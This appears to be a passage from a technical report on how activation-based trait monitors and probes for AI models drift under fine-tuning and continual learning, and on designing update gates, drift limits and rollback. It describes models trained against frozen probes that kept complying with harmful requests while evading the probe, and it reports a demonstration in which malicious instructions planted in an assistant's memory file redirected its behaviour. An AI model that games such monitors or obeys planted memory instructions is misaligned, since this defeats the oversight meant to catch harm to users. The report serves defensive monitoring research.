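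If the cosine between a trait's old and new directions is 0.5, a monitor that uses the old one will miss half the movement along the new one. A cosine of 0.5 can still look impressive in a paper, because random directions in a large network are almost perpendicular. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness (2026)* gives the cosine of two random directions as 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, for activations of 2,560 to 4,096 numbers. A cosine of 0.5 is at least 25 standard deviations above chance, so the two directions are clearly related.

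### How far fine-tuning turns a direction

Fine-tuning often leaves directions largely intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)*, researchers fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 personas. For each version, they fitted a new linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by projecting it onto a direction and adding a constant. The new probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the direction of the original model's probe.

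*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)* covers a longer stretch of training. Researchers extracted persona directions from early pretraining checkpoints and added them to the activations of the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The old directions still steered their traits, even after all of the post-training. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* points out that the study did not test fine-tuning a finished model. The latter paper also describes work by Soligo and colleagues (2025) on models misaligned by different narrow fine-tunes, whose misalignment directions had cosines above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. Those models all started from the same released checkpoint, so the result shows that separate updates can produce similar directions, but it doesn't show whether directions survive a long chain of updates.

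The refusal direction looks less stable. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-extracted it from three models at successive points in instruction fine-tuning. It drifted steadily in all three, changing most early on. If online updates behave the same way, a direction could lose accuracy fastest in the first weeks after release, when a developer has least reason to suspect it. Nabi also found that a direction rotated substantially under reinforcement learning.

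Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much such changes affect a monitor. He trained linear probes on two models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse, then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning.

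The median drop after LoRA was only 0.037, so the serious damage was concentrated in certain probes and layers. Across all the updates, the privacy probes had a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Training a model to remove private information did the most damage to the privacy probes, while safety training left the refusal probes fairly stable. A developer who finds that one trait's direction still works therefore can't assume that the others do.

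New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models still represented the difference between private and ordinary text, but along a somewhat different direction.

Trait directions are more likely to stop working when the base model is replaced than when it is fine-tuned. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, report that the inputs to a network's layers stay close to their original values during fine-tuning, but that in two image models pretrained on different data, these inputs formed similar patterns along unrelated axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found the same in small language models, where steering directions copied from one model to another could have the opposite of their intended effect. He also reports rotations between checkpoints of a single training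 run, but his largest models have 70 million weights, so this is weak evidence about commercial models. A product that switches to a new base model should still start with new directions.

### Shifted readings on an intact direction

Even a direction that still separates two kinds of text can give misleading readings if all the activations shift along it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated version of the model. Across 18 such comparisons using 16 public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

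AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. Both results are possible if, for example, the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts. AUC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

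A shift of all the activations along the trait direction is a worse problem for a trait drift monitor than a badly placed threshold, because that shift is what a trait reading measures. Kaplan found that the reading alone isn't enough to tell whether the change is harmful.

### Writing updates into a memory table

A developer could try to keep directions current by leaving most of the network unchanged. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compares places to store what a model learns. Wu used a version of Qwen3.8 that has an N-gram memory, a table with 320 million rows of numbers. For each token, the model looks up 16 rows based on the last two or three tokens and feeds their contents into its second layer. The rest of the network, which Wu calls the backbone, has 125 billion weights.

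The model learned seven tasks one after another, each of them to inflect words in a different language, such as Navajo or Albanian. In one version, training changed only the table rows that the task used. In another, called shared LoRA, it kept adjusting the same small set of added weights. In a third, merged LoRA, it trained a fresh set for each task and then merged that set into the backbone. After each task, Wu ran the same general maths and code prompts through the model and compared the activations with those of the original model:

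$$\text{change} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_x \lVert h_t(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h_0(x) \rVert^2}},$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the original activation for prompt $x$ and $h_t(x)$ the activation after task $t$. With a single prompt, an activation of length 10 that moves 2.6 units has changed by 26%. The table gives the change on maths prompts just before the model's final output step.

| Tasks learned | Memory table only | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
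|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 75% |
| 5 | 26% | 76% | 67% |
| 7 | 26% | 64% | 97% |

On code prompts, the changes after seven tasks were 15% for the memory table, 35% for merged LoRA and 39% for shared LoRA. The memory table's change levelled off after the first task, although later tasks kept rewriting rows. On maths prompts, the square of the total change was 15% of the sum of the squares of the seven individual changes for the memory table, about 40% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA. Perpendicular changes would have given 100%, so successive updates to the table largely cancelled out.

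Wu didn't test trait directions, so any benefit to a monitor is an inference. If a prompt doesn't read any rewritten row of the memory table, its activations stay the same at every layer. A direction extracted from such prompts, and any reading taken on them, would therefore stay the same too. For other prompts, the table's contents may have changed, but the layers that process them are the same as before. The advantage may also be larger at the middle layers, where monitors usually take their readings. At layer 24 of 48, the maths activations had changed by 9% with the memory table, 34% with merged LoRA and 57% with shared LoRA.

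But stable readings on general prompts could be misleading. The memory version's activations on prompts from the tasks it had learned moved by 39% on average after learning, about as much as with shared LoRA.

Chat formatting makes this more of a concern. Wu's maths and code prompts had none, but the language tasks used a chat template, whose tokens appear in every conversation, including at the end of the user's message. Later tasks rewrote the rows used for those tokens. Nghiem and colleagues took their trait readings at the end of the user's message, so such readings could change more than we would expect from Wu's general figures. Wu proposes keeping the template's rows fixed, which would also help keep trait readings stable.

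The memory table also learned less. After all seven tasks, the memory version answered 56.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 65.8% for shared LoRA and 69.0% for merged LoRA. The main results come from a single training run with one order of tasks. Wu also added an empty table to Llama-3-8B and found the same ranking on general prompts.

### When the reading becomes a training target

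Ordinary updates rotate a trait direction by accident. Rewarding a model for a good trait reading creates pressure to change the reading by whatever means is easiest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* tested this by training two models that complied with harmful requests to lower a probe's harmfulness score. In separate runs, the researchers kept the probe frozen, adjusted it after every model update, or replaced it with a newly trained one after every update.

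When the probe was frozen, the score improved until the probe flagged nothing, but the models still complied with harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary. For example, if harmful answers average +2 and harmless ones −2, with the boundary at 0, then training that lowers every score by 3 brings the harmful average to −1, which passes. The gap between the two groups is still 4, so the activations separate them as clearly as before. A trait reading along the same direction would have shown the shift as a large improvement.

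The researchers blocked this shortcut by refitting the probe after each update to the current model's activations on the same labelled texts, so the boundary moved with the activations. Harmful compliance then fell substantially, and retraining probes from scratch had a similar effect. Some refitted directions were nearly 90 degrees from the original ones (a cosine close to 0), so monitoring the original direction would have detected almost none of the movement along the new one.

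These models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, and many other answers were garbled. By contrast, a model trained against refitted probes for dishonesty contradicted its own stated beliefs less often under pressure, and its answers stayed coherent.

The study argues against a rule, defended by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on the signals they use to inspect a model. Its main evidence is that new probes fitted after training separated harmful from harmless text about as well as probes on the original models did. This held even after training against frozen probes, so the models still contained the information. But the training runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and the probes worked much better on some data than on others. For honesty, new probes reached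 an AUC of 0.99 on texts like those they were fitted on, but only about 0.7 on the test of honesty under pressure, where the original model's probe had also done poorly.

A developer who includes a trait reading in the reward should therefore not use the same frozen reading as evidence that the model is safe. Repeatedly choosing updates because they pass a check on the reading creates the same pressure, though more weakly.

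### Freezing the direction or extracting it again

A frozen direction measures every version of the model on the same scale, so a developer can compare this week's reading with the one from the release snapshot. But the direction may go out of date as the model learns. Extracting a new direction fixes this but changes the scale.

The toy example from the start of the report shows how. In the release snapshot, the average activation was (10, 5) and the direction for sycophancy (0.6, 0.8), which gave a reading of 10. After some update, the average activation on the fixed prompts is still (10, 5), but a new extraction gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two directions is 0.96, and the new reading is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. A developer who subtracted the old reading from the new would record a drift of +1, although the activations haven't moved. In general,

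$$v_t \cdot \bar{a}_t - v_0 \cdot \bar{a}_0 = v_0 \cdot (\bar{a}_t - \bar{a}_0) + (v_t - v_0) \cdot \bar{a}_t.$$

The first term on the right is drift measured along the old direction. The second comes from switching to the new direction, and it can be large even when the two directions differ by a small angle, because activation vectors are long compared with the shifts a monitor is meant to detect.

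The role-playing study had this problem with real models. The researchers scored 14,400 statements with every combination of original and fine-tuned models and probes. The original model's average score was −0.89 with its own probe and −1.32 with the probes fitted to the personas. The fine-tuned models averaged −1.24 with the original probe. Changing only the probe therefore shifted the average more than changing only the model, even though the probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each probe has its own added constant, which may account for part of the difference.

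A developer can avoid most of the confusion by storing the release snapshot's average activation for each set of prompts. After extracting a new direction, the developer projects both the stored and current averages onto it and computes the difference, $v_t \cdot (\bar{a}_t - \bar{a}_0)$. In the toy example, both readings are 11, so the drift is correctly 0. The choice between the old and new directions hardly matters if they give similar drifts, but if the drifts differ, the developer has a reason to run behavioural tests.

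Even with stored activations, the old model's reading on a new direction may mean little, because that direction may not have represented the trait in the release snapshot. An alarm calibrated on the old directions would also need recalibrating. The stored baseline should still come from the release snapshot, because Nghiem and colleagues' monitor failed when its starting model was already misaligned.

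### Checking whether a direction still works

The developer can test the old direction on held-out contrast examples, which are texts that clearly show the trait or its opposite and weren't used to extract the direction. The developer runs these texts through both versions of the model and compares how well the old direction separates the two groups. Duan counted a drop of 0.05 in AUC as serious and an AUC below 0.70 as failure. Separation doesn't measure a general shift in scores, so the developer should also check how the harmless examples score. In the first set of updates that Shire and Kim studied, a rule based on AUC caught only 2% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the rate from stored harmless prompts caught 92% of those cases and correctly cleared 90% of the updates without such a change.

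A direction can also separate texts without having much influence on what the model writes. To test its influence, a developer can repeat the steering test that Nghiem and colleagues used to choose their layers. If adding the direction raised a judge's sycophancy score by 20 points in the release snapshot but raises it by only 10 now, the direction probably influences the trait less than it did. The increase could also be smaller because the model is already so sycophantic that its score has little room to rise, so the developer should also subtract the direction and check whether the score falls.

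*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) shows why this steering test is needed. The researchers edited the weights of five models to remove or weaken the refusal direction, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, of which about 0.1% were refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. This training restored only about 1% of what the edit had taken from the weights. The models had regained the behaviour through other changes to the weights, so a reading on the old direction might well have missed it. A harmful trait might return in the same way. Glass and colleagues expect that steering along the old direction would no longer control the regained refusals, but they didn't test this.

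The remaining check is to extract the direction again and compute its cosine with the old one. With the method of Nghiem and colleagues, this takes 2,100 prompts for all seven traits. Extraction is noisy, so the cosine needs a baseline. If two extractions from the release snapshot, made with different questions, have a cosine of 0.95, then a cosine of 0.7 after an update suggests that the direction has changed, but 0.94 does not.

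When a check fails, a developer can repair the old direction instead of replacing it. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map that converts the new activations into the old model's coordinates. With this map, the frozen probes worked again in all 111 cases that needed repair. This method suits a probe that sorts users' requests, but it could hide the drift that a trait monitor is meant to detect. If the map includes a constant shift and the developer fits it by least squares on the monitoring prompts, the converted activations will have exactly the same average as the release snapshot's, so the monitor will show zero drift whatever the update did to the model.

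## Checking each online update before release

With an update gate, a developer takes trait readings on every online update and releases only the updates that pass. Researchers have tested several parts of the gate separately, but the whole gate, running on a model that keeps learning from its users, is still a proposal.

### What to fix at release

The gate compares each update with a fixed baseline. After the release snapshot passes its full safety evaluation, the developer extracts its trait directions and saves them with the monitoring prompts and the snapshot's average activation on those prompts. Nghiem and colleagues found that directions from the starting model still worked on later checkpoints in fine-tuning runs. Directions can still go out of date, so the developer also saves labelled examples for rechecking them.

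The developer then has to find out how far an ordinary, harmless update moves each reading. One way is to train 50 trial updates from the snapshot, each as large as a normal update and based on data that staff have reviewed, and to calculate the standard deviation of the resulting drifts, $\sigma$. If $r_t$ is the reading after update $t$, the size of an update's drift relative to this usual spread is

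$$z_t = \frac{r_t - r_{t-1}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.02 for sycophancy and a candidate update raises the reading by 0.05, $z$ is 2.5.

An estimate of $\sigma$ from fifty trial updates is typically within about 10% of the true value, and an estimate from ten is typically within about 24%. If harmless drifts follow a bell curve and their true spread is 24% larger than the estimate, they will exceed a limit of $z = 3$ about six times as often as the developer expects.

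The trial data also has to resemble what users will supply. In Kaplan's experiment, correct medical advice alone shifted a model's power-seeking reading a lot. If the spread were measured only on school maths, ordinary medical updates could therefore look alarming. Kaplan, like Nghiem and colleagues, measured harmless drift over whole fine-tuning runs, and the spread across thousands of small updates from real users may be quite different.

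### Building and reading a candidate

The developer trains each update on a copy of the model while users stay on the current version. The training program should have no control over the check that decides whether to release the update. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots that improve themselves, argues that no component that can change should both propose a change and judge it. A separate judge can still go out of date. In one system the review covers, 91% of the later attempts that a saved verifier passed should have failed.

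The gate runs the fixed prompts through the candidate and computes the readings. A reading taken before the model writes anything involves no random sampling, so repeating it on the same weights gives almost exactly the same number. Behavioural tests are less repeatable, as Kaplan found with his null test.

A product's behaviour also depends on the text it has saved. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) argues that assistants that rely on files of memories, skills and rules of conduct need a new evaluation when those files change. It cites a demonstration from March 2026 in which researchers at Cisco planted malicious instructions in the memory file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The assistant treated the file as authoritative, so its behaviour changed in later sessions and in other projects.

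The gate should therefore take each reading twice, once on the bare prompts and once with the stored memory loaded. If the sycophancy reading rises by 0.5 spreads on the bare prompts but by 3.5 with the memory loaded, the notes in memory are the more likely cause, and someone can read and correct them. These notes can also change between weight updates, so a large change to them should trigger its own check. Nghiem and colleagues didn't load stored memory, so their error rates may not apply to readings taken with it.

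### Release, hold or reject

The developer releases the candidate if every reading stays within its limits and the candidate does its job at least as well as the current version. If a reading crosses a limit, the developer holds the candidate for behavioural tests, because harmless training can also change the readings. The developer rejects the candidate if the tests find harm or if nobody can explain a large change in a reading.

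Those tests should cover every setting the product uses, including short reasoning or none. They also have to work as the model's knowledge changes, which can make the tests' stored answers wrong. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. In her example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even after the laws change. A test for sycophancy could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's. If the model praises the plan only when it belongs to the user, the tester can detect sycophancy without knowing how good the plan is. Like activation classifiers, the method was still untried in continual learning when she suggested it.

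Whatever the decision, the developer logs the training data, the readings, the test results and the exact versions involved, and keeps a version it can restore.

### Why one limit is not enough

A limit of $z = 3$ on how far each update can move a trait reading in the harmful direction stops sudden jumps but not slow drift. If every update moves the reading by $z = 1$ in that direction, none reaches the limit, but after 100 updates the reading has moved by 100 times the usual spread.

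Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, found the same problem with a different measure. They updated a language model eight times in a row and capped each update's KL divergence from the previous version at 0.7 bits per token. The average update measured between 0.25 and 0.45 bits, but the final model diverged from the original by 1.56 bits, more than twice the cap. Lowering the cap to 0.5 bits reduced the final divergence only to 1.46.

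A running sum detects persistent movement. It starts at zero, and after each update it becomes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5).$$

Subtracting 0.5 from each change in the reading allows for ordinary variation, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero when harmless updates move the reading up and down at random. If every update moves the reading by +1, the sum grows by 0.5 each time and reaches an alarm level of 5 at the tenth update. Factories have long used this method, called CUSUM, to detect when a machine has started to go slightly wrong.

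The running sum would produce few false alarms under ideal conditions. If harmless drifts are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 940 updates. With an update every five hours, that means one every 195 days for a single trait, or about one every 28 days for seven unrelated traits. Real drift comes in uneven steps, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in a real product.

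The running sum still does not detect a persistent drift smaller than the allowance. If every update moves the reading by +0.4, the sum never leaves zero. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the total distance from the release snapshot, $(r_t - r_0)/\sigma$, which is the sum of all the $z$ values so far. The table shows when each limit would raise an alarm.

| Drift | Limit of 3 per update | Running sum reaches 5 | Total distance reaches 20 |
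|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of +4, then none | Update 1 | Never | Never |
| +1 at every update | Never | Update 10 | Update 20 |
| +0.4 at every update | Never | Never | Update 50 |

The total limit can't be very tight, because harmless updates also add up. If their directions are random, the typical distance from the start is 10 times the spread of a single update after 100 updates, and 20 times after 400. Harmless updates may also share a direction. A product that never stops learning will therefore probably reach any total limit eventually, and it is sensible to run a new full safety evaluation when it does.

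If the model passes, the developer can make it the new release snapshot and measure later updates against it. The developer should also keep the original readings, because a series of approved snapshots can drift just as approved updates can. A limit on total distance makes updates bounded in the sense used in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, but only for the traits the limit covers.

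The limits also have to suit the model. In the small models that Paula and colleagues trained, Gemma reached a KL divergence of 3.0 from its starting point while learning to classify central-bank statements, and its accuracy on that task rose by 33 percentage points. Qwen reached 3.3 after learning three subjects, and its average score was still higher than before training. A shared limit of 2.5 would have stopped both models. Across 18 checkpoints, accuracy tended to be lower when divergence was larger (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was only −0.29 when the models learned the subjects in reverse order. Paula and colleagues conclude that KL divergence isn't yet reliable enough to set thresholds for intervention.

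### False alarms and rare dangers

Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor that missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. They measured these rates on short fine-tuning runs that started from clean models, so the rates can only illustrate the workload of checking online updates.

A model updated every five hours produces an average of 4.8 candidate updates a day. If all of them are safe, a check with a 2.0% error rate would raise a false alarm about every ten days, which a small team could investigate. At the same error rate, a million personal models updated daily would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day. In one of Chan's scenarios, half of the world's adults, or roughly 3 billion people, each have a constantly learning assistant. Even one update a day per assistant would produce about 60 million false alarms a day.

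Most alarms would also be false if dangerous updates are rare. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 updates if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100) | 98 | 2 |
| Safe (99,900) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 98 of the 2,096 flags are right, or about one in 21. In the original test, 213 of 218 were right. The error rates are the same in both cases, and a larger share of flags was right in the original test only because almost half of its checkpoints were dangerous.

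This is another reason to run behavioural tests on flagged updates. If those tests catch 95% of dangerous updates and wrongly fail 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, they would fail about 93 dangerous and 100 safe updates out of the 2,096 flagged. Nearly half of the updates that failed would be dangerous. For a million personal models, though, running the 72 questions from Nghiem and colleagues' misalignment test would require generating about 1.5 million answers a day and grading each twice.

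If there were a million updates a day and one in 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor would also miss about 18 dangerous updates a day. At the 21.7% miss rate that Nghiem and colleagues found for full fine-tuning, it would miss 217.

False alarms could also come in clusters, which the average doesn't show. Each candidate starts from the last version and usually has similar readings, so once a model has drifted harmlessly into the range that triggers an alarm, later versions could keep triggering it. A developer might see no false alarms for months, then one at every update until somebody recalibrates the monitor.

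### Gates that researchers have tested

Hoy and Celik designed their gate to stop a model from forgetting facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight short items in turn and tested it with questions about the earlier items. Different versions of the gate limited the loss of correct answers, the loss of confidence, or KL divergence. When an update exceeded the limit, the gate searched for the largest fraction of the update that would pass. It rejected the update if even a tenth of it exceeded the limit.

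With a limit of 7 percentage points on lost answers, the program scaled down 41 of the 84 updates it checked and rejected none. Accuracy was about 5 points higher on average than without any updates, compared with 2 points higher under the KL limit of 0.7 bits and 2.5 points lower under the tighter KL limit of 0.5 bits. All three sets of models ended at a similar distance from the original, 1.4 to 1.6 bits. Each result comes from only 12 runs and is noisy, but together they suggest that limiting how much a model changes protects accuracy less well than testing each update for lost answers.

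Scaling down saves useful updates, but it is risky in a gate based on traits. If a harmful update has a $z$ of 5.8, half of it has a $z$ of about 2.9 and passes a limit of 3. If the next batch of user data pushes the same way, another half passes, and the model has moved the full 5.8. The limit on single updates misses this, but the running sum has reached 4.8 and would raise an alarm on the third such update.

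A newer proposal puts more weight on the worst case. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, set aside part of each new batch of data before training. These held-out inputs, called anchors, play no part in training later updates. The gate then blends the old weights with the candidate's,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}},$$

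and chooses the largest $\alpha$ it has tested for which

$$\max_{x \in A} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is the set of anchors, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_\alpha$ are the output probabilities of the old and blended models. The gate rejects the update if only $\alpha = 0$ passes. Because the gate uses the maximum, averaging can't hide a large change on one anchor. A trait gate could similarly record the largest drift on any single prompt as well as the mean.

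The guarantee implied by "certified" in the title depends on two assumptions. Every input that matters must lie within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, and the divergence must change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The divergence on any of those inputs is then at most $\epsilon + L\rho$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this limit is 0.25, five times the one tested at the anchors. Ariq and Shahid's experiment tested the gate but didn't estimate $L$ or $\rho$, so it didn't test the guarantee.

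Random anchors are also likely to miss rare dangers. If one request in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a random set of 1,280 anchors has only a 12% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 anchors, so the developer has to add such cases deliberately.

Ariq and Shahid tested the gate on a small classifier that recognises six activities, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensors. The classifier learned from five groups of people in turn.

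| Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost on earlier groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a gate | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Replay of old examples | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| Gate with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

The gate prevented a loss of about one point but blocked more than half of the improvement from continued training. The frozen classifier also forgot nothing, because it had stopped learning, so Ariq and Shahid require each update to pass a separate test of usefulness on fresh data. The experiment provides little evidence about language models, where both the possible harm and the value of learning are far greater.

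They also recommend a cumulative limit and regular comparison with a stable reference, and their mathematics shows why. For a task with one decision and a reward between 0 and 1, an update with a guaranteed divergence of at most 0.05 can change the average reward by at most $\sqrt{0.05/2} \approx 0.16$. These bounds add up, and after seven updates their sum exceeds 1, the largest change possible, so the guarantee no longer rules out any change in the average reward.

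### Drift bounds, logs and separate parts

In a post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds as a regulatory requirement. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would be evaluated again if it moved too far. This corresponds to the limit on total distance. The initiative acknowledges that none of the post's proposals is fully developed.

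It also proposes mandatory logs of what a model learned in use. If a model causes harm, the fault could lie in its original training, its later learning or both, and without a log nobody may be able to tell which. Ariq and Shahid suggest a practical form in which each decision produces a record of the data, the settings, the scores, the anchor that changed most, and a digital fingerprint of the old, candidate and released models. The log also includes failed and rejected updates. It contains sensitive data because it records what the model learned from its users' conversations.

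Another proposal in the Oxford post is to separate stable components, which would hold the safety behaviour, from plastic ones that learn. Chan similarly asks whether existing methods, such as replay or elastic weight consolidation, could give a network a core that doesn't change. Separation would make an update easier to undo, since the developer could remove or replace the plastic part. The gate would still be needed, because a frozen component responds to whatever the plastic one passes to it. A refusal can therefore fail even when the weights that produce refusals haven't changed.

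The proposals differ mainly in what they measure and what happens after a failed check.

| Proposal | What it limits | After a failed check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoy and Celik | Lost answers, lost confidence or KL divergence at each update | Scale down or reject | Eight factual updates to a 7-billion-weight model |
| Ariq and Shahid | Largest KL divergence on held-out inputs | Scale down or reject | A small sensor classifier |
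| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Distance from the evaluated model | Evaluate again | Policy outline, no experiment |
| Trait gate | Drift of each reading per update, over time and in total | Hold for behavioural tests | Tests of the readings, but not of the gate |

### Harms outside the monitored traits

A release check that measures only seven traits can pass an update that changes a different trait or causes harm only in certain contexts, and a developer can't list every possible harm in advance.

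As a partial remedy, the gate can subtract the movement that the monitored directions account for and compare the size of the remainder with the usual spread. An unusually large remainder would not show what had changed, so the right response is to hold the update and test it widely.

The developer can also run full behavioural tests on a random sample of the updates that pass the gate. If the tests find nothing dangerous in 300 of them, the developer can be about 95% confident that the tests would find danger in fewer than 1% of all passing updates. This would reveal a gate that had stopped working, but 300 updates are too few to confirm a rate as low as the one in the earlier example, where only 2 in about 98,000 passing updates were dangerous.

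A harmless candidate can still lead to harmful later versions, because its answers influence the feedback that trains the next one. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* argues that evaluators should study how behaviour develops as a system learns, using sandboxes to draw out possible developments and monitors to forecast them. A developer could let a copy of the candidate learn from simulated users for 100 updates and measure its behaviour along the way. This would take too much computation to do for every release, but it could be part of the full evaluation of a new snapshot. The simulated users might also fail to reproduce the reactions that make real feedback go wrong.

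### Updates that pass by chance

A developer whose update fails will be tempted to train it again with a different random seed. Suppose the data is harmful and the gate misses 1.8% of the dangerous updates it produces. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.982^{10} \approx 17\%.$$

With 38 attempts, the chance that at least one bad update passes the check is about 50%. Updates trained on the same data resemble each other, so the chance may be lower in practice. Even so, retraining until an update passes turns a small error rate into a large one. The developer should log every attempt and treat a failure as evidence against the data as well as against that set of weights.

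Selection also happens without deliberate retries, because over thousands of decisions the gate rejects updates that move the readings and keeps those that cause harm without moving them. Ariq and Shahid acknowledge that repeated acceptance and rejection leak information about held-out anchors even if training never uses them directly. A second set of prompts and directions, used only at full evaluations, would help show whether this has happened. If the everyday readings look steady while those from the second set have moved, the everyday readings are no longer good evidence. Each use of the second set also leaks some information, so the developer needs to replace it from time to time.

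### The cost of waiting

Taking the readings is quick, but behavioural tests take longer. On a five-hour cycle, a model would lose about a tenth of its learning time if a false alarm held it for a day every ten days. While a candidate waits, products that train on their own users' reactions also keep collecting reactions to the old version. If the candidate is later released, that data suits the next update less well.

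Delaying an update to check it can do harm if the update fixes a problem. A retention gate measures change from old behaviour, so a correction to a model that has become too flattering may look like dangerous drift. Counting only harmful changes in trait readings reduces this problem, but correcting one trait may shift others. Ariq and Shahid say that a gate must not block necessary corrections, and call for explicit exceptions authorised by a person. In an emergency, the quickest safe option is usually to restore an earlier version that has already passed the checks.

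A delay of an hour or a day seems acceptable for a model with millions of users, because one bad update reaches all of them. It is harder to justify for a personal model that has learned its owner's preferred date format. A developer could reserve the longest tests for large updates and widely used models, as long as the running sum and the total limit still cover the small updates.

### Undoing and repairing an update

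The pre-release check detects drift but doesn't correct it. After an update is rejected, the same users keep giving the same feedback, so the next candidate will probably drift in the same direction. The developer has to change the data or the reward, or add replay of earlier safety examples, and then train again.

The log can help the developer find the cause of drift. If one of 16 batches is responsible, the developer can train on half of them, check whether the drift appears, and repeat with the half that contains the bad batch, which identifies it in four rounds of training. This works poorly if the drift comes from a slight bias in every batch, such as users' preference for flattery. In that case, only changing the reward will help.

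If the drift has already reached users, the developer also has to choose which version to restore. The one just before the alarm may be nearly as bad as the current one. A better guess is the last version at which the running sum was zero, because persistent drift probably began after that point. In the example where every update adds +1, the alarm comes at the tenth update, but the sum was last at zero before the first, so the developer should restore the version from before the first update and lose all ten.

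A developer can restore an earlier version of a model only if it has kept a copy. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a version every five hours for a month takes about 2.3 terabytes, which is cheap for one product. Storing one full copy of each of a million personal models would take 16 petabytes, so their developer would probably store only a small set of LoRA weights for each user. Paula and colleagues leave automatic restoration of checkpoints to future work. Hoy and Celik tested gates that act before an update takes effect, as did Ariq and Shahid.

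Restoring the old weights doesn't always undo a bad update. If the assistant saved notes while it was misbehaving, the old model will read them, so the developer has to restore the memory too. The reward model may also have learned from the bad period. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that a rollback restores only the state of the computer. It won't retrieve a sent email or close a security hole in code that a customer has already installed. A new version should therefore start with a small share of users and without permission to take irreversible actions.
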